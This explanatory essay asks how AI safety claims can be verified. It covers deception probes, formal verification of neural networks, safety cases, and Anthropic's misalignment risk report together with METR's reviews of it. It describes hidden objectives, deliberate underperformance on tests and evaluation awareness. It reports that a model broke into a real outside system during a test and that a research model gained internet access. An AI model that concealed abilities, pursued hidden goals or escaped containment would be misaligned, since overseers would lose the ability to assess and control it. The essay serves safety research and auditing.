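Seth and Sankarapu describe interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers, as "not yet mature enough" to close the gap on its own. One difficulty is superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has activations, so a single activation may respond to several unrelated things.

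They propose a voluntary trial instead. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses detailed requests for help with making bioweapons, and back it with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether something is present, in this case a request of that kind
- an activation-patching experiment that identifies which parts of the model produce the refusal
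- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training created the mechanism

An independent auditor would repeat each analysis inside secure hardware to keep the weights from leaking, and would publish the result even if it was a failure. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They call the full programme "aspirational" for models with more than 405 billion.

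The proposal is sensible, but its example claim is about behaviour, and ordinary tests can already do a lot to check whether a model refuses. Seth and Sankarapu exclude any claim that an auditor can't decide using a set of held-out examples. That seems to rule out claim B, that a model has no hidden objective, which is the sort of claim they say most needs internal evidence.

### Numbers that nobody understands

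The main objection to this view is that someone can read a number without understanding it. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) fits this objection, though the article is about access to companies' operations.

Ashby uses rubber as an example in S.6/18. Chemists spent years looking for whatever makes a molecule of rubber contract, but a single stretched molecule stays stretched when released. Rubber contracts because its many molecules jostle one another into shorter shapes. An auditor could likewise inspect every weight in a model and find nothing that looks like deception, because deception would come from many weights acting together.

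Those who favour internal access can reply that prediction may require understanding only a few variables. Observer One didn't know what Z was made of, and needed only to know that state y goes with B. In S.6/19, Ashby discusses astrophysicists who study clusters of 20,000 stars. The useful question is usually a simple one, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Mathematicians have methods that answer it without computing every star's path, which would fill many volumes with tables. Similarly, an auditor doesn't need 655,360 explanations per token if one reliable warning sign is enough.

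There is some evidence that such signs exist. In experiments by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Seth and Sankarapu cite, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would correctly flag about 97 of every 100,000 responses and wrongly flag 999. That is far too many false alarms to conclude from a single flag that a model is deceptive, but the probe would cut the number of responses a person has to check from 100,000 to about 1,100.

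Other probes have detected things that the output doesn't show. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusing a request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began. Someone who read only the answer couldn't tell that the model had been heading towards a refusal before it complied.

The reply works best for behaviour that researchers have already seen. One learned to watch for y because B had appeared in front of One at least once. Nobody has a collection of real hidden objectives to learn from, so researchers use stand-ins, such as lies they instructed a model to tell, and hope that real hidden objectives look similar inside the model. A developer could also train a model to give tidy probe readings that have little to do with how it behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu raise this risk, and hope that three different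 kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one. If the trial doesn't produce results that others can reproduce, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

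## The view that some safety claims can be proved

A developer with a model's weights knows exactly which mathematical function the model computes, and mathematicians often prove things about functions that nobody could describe in full. One example is in S.6/19, where Ashby credits Henri Poincaré with leading physicists to methods for determining whether a star cluster will end up as a ball or a disc. Ashby also mentions a "stability" theory that can be used in a similar way on equations whose full solutions would be unmanageable, and he hoped psychologists would study the brain this way.

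A pendulum with friction shows how such an argument works. If its angle is θ and its speed is v, its energy (in suitable units) is E = v²/2 + 1 − cos θ. The laws of motion make E change at the rate −cv², where c is a positive number that measures the friction. That rate is never positive, so the energy never grows, and a pendulum released from rest can't swing higher than its starting point. This proves a limit on every future swing without calculating the angle at each moment, which no simple formula gives. Mathematicians call E a Lyapunov function.

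People who want proofs about neural networks are looking for arguments like this one, which don't require anyone to know what each weight does.

### A bound on a very small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU is the rule that replaces every negative number with zero. How large can f get? There are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all. Interval arithmetic instead works out the smallest and largest value that each step could produce:

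1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. After ReLU, each of them lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

So f ≤ 2 for every allowed input. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false bound, but this bound is loose because f never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two differences are negatives of each other and so can't both be positive. If a safety rule required f ≤ 1.5, f would satisfy it, but this calculation couldn't prove that.

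To get the true bound from intervals, a verifier has to split the problem into cases. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is zero and f = x₁ − x₂. Where x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and f = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 10⁹⁰. The verifier can instead split the input ranges. Halving the range of both inputs gives four squares, and interval arithmetic proves f ≤ 1 on each. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of every one gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

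A cleverer bound avoids the split here. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its two end points. Using this line for z = x₁ − x₂ and again for −z gives

f ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z's cancel because the linear bounds preserve the relationship that the intervals discarded. The best current verifiers propagate linear bounds like these through a network, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose.

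Probably no verifier can be fast on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with yes/no variables. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLUs, which can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can.

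### What verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Each question consisted of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied a lot:

| Network | Weights | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence |
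| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 numbers that describe the aircraft |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values, each by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values |

VGG16 has 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it were easier because they let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, and their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. A large language model has more than a million times as many weights as these transformers.

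One group of questions uses the same kind of argument as the pendulum. Researchers trained a small network to steer a simulated drone and trained a second function to serve as the drone's "energy". The verifier has to prove that this function meets the conditions for a Lyapunov function. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, but a computer can do it by trial and error because the proof doesn't depend on how the function was found.

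There is still a large gap between how well a network performs and how well it can be proved to perform. Researchers had trained one image classifier in the competition to be easy to certify, and it gets 83.5% of its test images right. Even so, in longer runs, α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For another 6.6%, it was still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

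Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, even if the method behind them is sound. One unfinished tool, Agate, gave 955 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers created it with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "proved" with no supporting proof is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

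### Attempts on language models

Nobody has verified a useful safety property of a whole large language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and they apply them to one layer at a time. Interpretability researchers replace parts of a model with simplified networks to make it easier to understand, and Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a replacement's output can differ from the original's. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proved limits were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so the verifier's imprecision wasn't the only cause. Retraining one replacement using the verifier's bounds cut the proved limit by about 90%.

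*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2's attention heads, the components that determine which tokens the model draws information from. It tests whether a head still gives the most weight to the same token when the numbers representing the text shift slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer as having the same function, detecting repeated names. With a shift of 0.0005, the top token provably stayed the same on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. Ordinary inspection of the same sentences would not have revealed this difference.

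This is a good use of proof, but the certified region is tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of token, so only one of the infinitely many points in the region corresponds to an actual text. For deeper layers, they also estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of up to 2. That may well be enough in practice, but it's a weaker guarantee than interval arithmetic gives.

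It is easier to prove that a language model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model gives each possible reply an exact probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt, steer a search towards harmful replies, and add up the probabilities of those they find. If the search finds three, with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt is at least 3.5 in a million. The steering can be crude, because a poor search makes this lower bound weaker but not incorrect.

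An upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply would be more useful for safety, but Nazeri and colleagues can offer only a statistical one, based on sampling. Someone could try to prove an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies, but there are so many possible long replies that any list would usually cover almost none of the total probability.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

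A proof doesn't require complete understanding of a model, but partial understanding can greatly reduce the computation needed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a black box.

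They then worked out how the models do the task. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This allowed them to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and to use worst-case reasoning for the rest. Further shortcuts used more detail about how the model spreads its attention:

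| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

These are proofs of the same kind of statement as claim A, a failure rate over a stated mix of inputs. The second takes about four million times less compute than the first and still gives a meaningful guarantee. But the third can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 30%, although the models actually fail about 8 times in 10,000.

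The bounds weaken because part of each model looks like noise to the researchers, and a proof has to cover the case where that noise does as much damage as possible. Suppose ten components each have an unexplained part that shifts the result up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained parts "structureless errors", and in a deep model they can compound from layer to layer.

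Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), they report that the bounds held for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models they couldn't bound did not work the way they had proposed. A failed proof can therefore expose a wrong explanation, so the method is useful to interpretability researchers even if they never need the guarantee.

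Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. So far, the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers. For a whole model, the errors add up until the bound is useless, even in a model with only 33 million weights that writes children's stories.

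### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan to prove claims about what an AI system does in the world. Under their definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model can leave out irrelevant detail, and it can err on the side of pessimism, as interval arithmetic does.

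Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple led at first. The original aim was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying it only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time.

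Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, also reports that the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's reason, given in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on.

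The programme still covers neural networks that control machinery, but its initial focus is cybersecurity, where much of the work is proving properties of conventional software. The change is sensible, but it leaves the question of whether a general-purpose language model can be guaranteed safe about as open as it was in 2024.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the dependability of computer systems, doubt that such guarantees are coming soon. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals "speculative" and prefer to surround an AI system with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. They accept that this approach also has limits. A component that guards a self-driving car, for instance, has to recognise other vehicles and probably needs AI to do so.

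In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects mainly to the world model. He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve systems too complex to model accurately, with starting conditions that nobody can measure well enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a pessimistic model is enough, and that may be true for a power grid. But for DNA, a model pessimistic enough to be trustworthy might reject nearly every sequence, including the useful ones.

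### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is an abstract object, but Fetzer argued that no proof can establish what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because that is a physical process. Several prominent computer scientists protested, partly because they had never claimed that a proof could make hardware infallible.

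Fetzer's distinction is correct, and it fits Ashby's claim, since engineers learn whether a chip works by sending signals in and seeing what comes out. But a proof still changes what they need to test. They no longer have to test whether any input will make the program do something dangerous, only whether the chip carries out its instructions correctly, which they know much better how to check.

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. Their stated assumptions were that the compiler, the hardware, some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code all worked correctly. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some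 processors by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

Stating a proof's assumptions lets an auditor see what to check, but it doesn't make them true. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring small differences in timing. The proofs about seL4 remained valid because they didn't cover timing, but anyone who had taken them to mean that no secret could leak was wrong.

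Neural networks have a similar problem with rounding. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network with a proved limit of 1 might output 1.0000001. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned full points, but couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call their rule a compromise and say it can't settle the closest cases for every implementation. A safety limit with some margin would avoid most of these rounding problems.

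### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, as evidence that nobody can ever verify AI. The theorem is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

This doesn't directly apply to a fixed network with bounded input. If a model accepts at most 100 tokens, it has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer could in principle run them all and record the results. In practice this would take far too much computation, but cleverer methods can reduce the amount. Gross and colleagues reduced the computation they needed by a factor of four million.

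The theorem becomes more relevant when a model works as an agent that writes and runs its own programs, with no fixed limit on memory. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, especially if they write it with a proof in mind, as the developers of seL4 did.

### When proofs are cheap

AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer can check line by line, so the 20 person-years spent on seL4 are a poor guide to how much work future proofs will take. Readers don't have to follow such a proof or trust its author, because a small program checks it. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine carefully.

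A specification can be wrong in simple ways. A firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies the rule "never let an unauthorised message through", and an AI system rewarded for producing verified firewalls might well produce one like that. Someone has to notice that the rule should also specify which messages must get through. Dalrymple points out that proofs are harder to cheat on than ordinary tests, because they have to cover every case. A proof does cover every case in the specification, but it gives no protection if the specification itself is bad.

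One of the sentence classifiers in the verification competition detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took many such questions, generated paraphrases, and used another network to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. They then drew a box around each group of paraphrases, and a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box, and the proof doesn't cover the network that produces the numbers. The boxes are a precise substitute for all the ways of asking the question, and only people can judge how good a substitute they are.

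Claim C, that a stated function never exceeds a stated bound, avoids this difficulty because it is already in mathematical form. Once someone has supplied the function, the allowed inputs and the bound, everyone agrees on what would count as a proof. Claim B, that a model has no hidden objective, has no agreed translation into that form. Here are two attempts:

- *For every allowed text, the model never gives a harmful reply.* This needs a definition of "harmful". Nazeri and colleagues leave that to an outside judge, which could be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. It is also a claim about behaviour, and a model could have a hidden objective that never leads to a harmful reply on the allowed texts.
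- *For every allowed text, a deception probe never reads above 0.5.* This has exactly the form of claim C, and a much better verifier might prove it one day. The proof would be about the probe's reading, and whether that reading tracks deception would remain an empirical question.

So even with faster computers, researchers couldn't prove claim B until they agreed on how to define an objective in terms of weights, activations or outputs. The best definition might leave out some of what worried them.

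For now, the most useful proofs may be about what a model can access. In a project for the US defence agency DARPA, engineers put seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, on an uncrewed helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of one part of its computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers could crash that part but couldn't break out of it or disrupt the flight. A similar proof could show that a language model can't read files outside its own compartment, whatever its objectives are, as long as the hardware behaves as assumed. The proof wouldn't cover what the model might persuade a person to do through the text it is allowed to send out.

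## The view that assurance is a matter of degree

The proof used to protect DARPA's helicopter depended on an assumption about the hardware. Engineers could support this assumption with tests but couldn't prove it. Every claim about a deployed system rests on a similar assumption. People who see assurance as a matter of degree conclude that nobody ever fully verifies such a claim, and that auditors should ask how much confidence the evidence justifies.

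The best-known version of the argument is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, which Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz published in *Science* in 1994. They were worried partly about groundwater models that officials used to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place, and that some agencies called "validated". They argued that verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where nothing depends on undiscovered facts. Natural systems are open. Geologists, for example, know the rock only where someone has drilled, and they fill in the rest with assumptions.

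Successful predictions don't solve the problem, because a wrong model can also make them. In a simple groundwater model, water levels depend on the ratio of how fast rain soaks in to how easily water flows through the rock. Doubling both leaves the level in every well unchanged but makes contaminated water travel twice as fast. A geologist's model could match every well perfectly and still be badly wrong about when the contamination will reach a village. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only *confirm* a model, and that confirmation is always partial. It grows with the number and variety of observations.

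The ecologist Edward Rykiel replied in 1996 that validation normally means only that a model is accurate enough for its intended use under stated conditions. Many models meet that standard. He was right about how the word is used, but "accurate enough" is a judgement of degree, so he also gives up on full verification.

An auditor of a language model, unlike the geologist, knows the weights exactly. The function they define is a closed system, so people can prove things about it. But claim A is about what happens in the hospital that uses the model, and the hospital is an open system, with new patients, new staff and new ways of writing notes. The argument from openness applies equally to a bathroom scale and a forecast of the climate in 2100, so it doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust either. Auditors therefore need a way to set out the evidence and the doubts.

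### A safety case for claim A

Safety engineers do this with a safety case. Its author divides the main claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence, then looks for doubts that would defeat the argument, known as defeaters. Here is a short one for claim A, that the model leaves an allergy out of fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries of a hospital's notes:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
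|---|---|---|
| The test notes resemble the notes the model will receive | Staff drew 30,000 notes at random from the past year | The hospital opens a children's ward |
| The model left out no allergies in the test | Pharmacists compared every summary with its note | The pharmacists missed some omissions |
| The hospital runs the same model as in the test | Engineers check the version and settings daily | The supplier alters the model but keeps the version number |
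| Staff will notice if the failure rate rises | Pharmacists check 200 summaries a week | A rare failure seldom appears among 200 summaries |

If nothing defeats these sub-claims, 30,000 summaries without a failure are just enough to support claim A with 95% confidence.

The hospital could investigate the doubt about the pharmacists by mixing in some summaries with deliberate omissions and counting how many the pharmacists catch. If they caught 80%, a true failure rate of 1.25 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 10,000, so the clean result would no longer support claim A. The hospital could fix this by testing another 7,500 notes, provided the pharmacists found no omissions in those either.

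The weekly check would be slow to reveal a rise in the failure rate. If the rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the pharmacists would come across a failure about once every five weeks, and they would miss a fifth of those. No test on last year's notes can show what will happen on the children's ward, so the author of the case has to say that the case lapses if the ward opens.

### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

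Bloomfield and Rushby, who doubt that Guaranteed Safe AI will arrive soon, have developed a stricter way of writing these arguments, called Assurance 2.0. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they say that an assurance case (a broader term for a safety case) should justify "indefeasible confidence". Philosophers call a justification indefeasible if no further truth would overturn it. Nobody can check every further truth, so in practice the case's author has to search thoroughly for doubts and show that none of those remaining could change the decision. Small doubts can stay if their consequences are negligible.

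Assurance 2.0 also requires that if the sub-claims are true, the main claim must be true. The table above doesn't meet this requirement, because last year's notes can resemble next year's in most respects but differ in how doctors record allergies. The author would have to add and defend a premise about that difference. Reviewers then weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A pharmacist who approves every summary after a two-second glance produces the same clean record in both cases, so that record is not evidence for the claim.

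This view is more demanding than it may sound. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of four independent sub-claims should be only 66% sure that all four are true. And a lot of moderately good evidence isn't enough if one unanswered doubt could reverse the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a language model can meet this standard by itself. They require near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and consider this infeasible for machine learning. Nor can anyone list a general-purpose model's hazards in advance without knowing what people will use it for. They call language models "completely unpredictable" because such models have no explicit model of the world. That is too strong, since the hospital could have good evidence for claim A without anyone understanding how the model writes a summary.

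Their remedy of guarding the model with simpler systems is still useful. The hospital could add an ordinary program that compares each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record and blocks any summary that omits an entry. If the model leaves out an allergy once in 1,000 summaries and the guard catches 95% of those omissions, 1 summary in 20,000 would get through with an allergy missing. The model and guard together would then satisfy claim A, which the model alone would fail.

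This calculation holds only if the 95% applies to the mistakes the model actually makes. The model and the guard could easily both miss an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in passing and never entered in the list. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much a second, different system helps in any particular case.

### Grades for audits and grades for claims

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade how thorough an audit has been. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, auditors can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and an examination of risks across the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, but Brundage and colleagues want the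 leading companies to run early trials of them.

Even the highest assurance level doesn't mean a model is safe, so a reader needs to know both how strong the company's claim is and how well someone has checked it. A claim of "very low risk" after a light review may deserve less trust than a claim of "moderate risk" after a thorough one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. One section is about misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends its developers didn't intend. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low,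 and based this on eight claims. Five of them answer these questions:

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong abilities that they conceal? | Unlikely |
| Do they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed? | Very unlikely |
| How much harm should people expect from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts? | Low |
| Would catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment be mitigated? | Likely |
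| Would catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment be mitigated? | Somewhat likely |

The other three are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that the company has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The answer "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the reasons behind it. Anthropic gives four: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. By its own wording, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If an auditor starts with a 20% probability of hidden misalignment and each reason divides the odds by three, four independent reasons bring the probability down to 0.3%. If all four depend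 on the same assumption, they may be worth no more than one, which would bring the probability down only to 7.7%. These numbers are invented, but the reasons probably do overlap somewhat. Experience with earlier models and clean test results on the new ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment.

METR published its review of this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident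 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument. This is reasonable, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its objectives are. Limited capability therefore mostly removes the need to show claim B, that the model has no hidden objective, which is the hardest thing to show. Some need remains because a model could do badly on tests on purpose. Anthropic's first claim, about concealed abilities, is meant to rule this out. That claim is easier to support than claim B, because a model concealing a strong ability would also have to conceal it from the staff who use it all day.

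METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, helps explain the distrust of alignment tests. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

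That last piece of evidence was less complete than it seemed. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. METR's statement was still accurate, because it was about public use. But nobody at METR or Anthropic knew of the incident in March, and a lack of known incidents can't rule out ones that nobody has noticed.

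### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

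The company had introduced them by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Someone can test the 35-second figure with a stopwatch, and it is useful whatever objectives the model has. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. A safety case that relies on this figure therefore needs another sub-claim, that a person or a monitor would notice the problem in time, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident. The main practical benefit of writing a safety case is that the company has to state awkward sub-claims like this one alongside the impressive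 ones.

### Confidence without a track record

A rating of "low risk of catastrophe" can't be checked the way a weather forecast can, because there has never been a catastrophe of the relevant kind. When forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about 70 of every 100 such days. Without a similar check for catastrophes, critics can fairly ask what the difference between "very low" and "low" means.

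Waiting for a track record wouldn't help much. Suppose one company's true risk is 1 in 1,000 per reporting period and another's is 1 in 100. After ten periods, the safer company has a 99% chance of a clean record and the other has a 90% chance, so their records will probably look identical despite the tenfold difference in risk.

Defenders of graded confidence can reply that the sub-claims are easier to score. A company can have its staff imitate a misbehaving model, record how sure it is that its monitors will catch them, and count how often the monitors fail. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend early warning and the detection of near misses for systems that are too important to fail. The cybersecurity incidents could serve as near misses. An auditor could ask how likely Anthropic had thought such incidents were before they happened, and give its later estimates less weight if it had thought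 them very unlikely.

This reply works well for monitors and ordinary accidents, but less well for a hidden objective, because methods that catch staff imitating misbehaviour may not catch a model that is better at concealment than they are. For claims about hidden objectives, the graded words express only the judgement of informed people. They are still more useful than a bare "safe" or "unsafe", because another expert can say which step they would rate differently.

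### Developers who write their own cases

The company that wants to release a model usually writes the argument for its safety and chooses the evidence, although it has an obvious interest in the answer. This can go wrong even when people follow the proper format. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway", and so missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

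Outside reviewers are the usual answer, but some critics don't think the current ones are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also admits that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

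The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it removed nothing, and it gave up that right only under the newer arrangement. The claim that METR is no check at all is less convincing, because METR told the public that Anthropic's report was far from adequate on its central question. Preparing for outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, did not find the January incident, which came to light while the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

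Stronger rules could address some of the remaining worries. OpenAI's arrangement with its outside assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria, and want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they review.

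### When models stop being too weak

The most serious objection to METR's conclusion is that it will not hold for long. The strongest part of the case was that the models had limited capability, and developers are working as fast as they can to make models more capable.

Models' abilities are also becoming difficult to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. Anthropic had met the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead.

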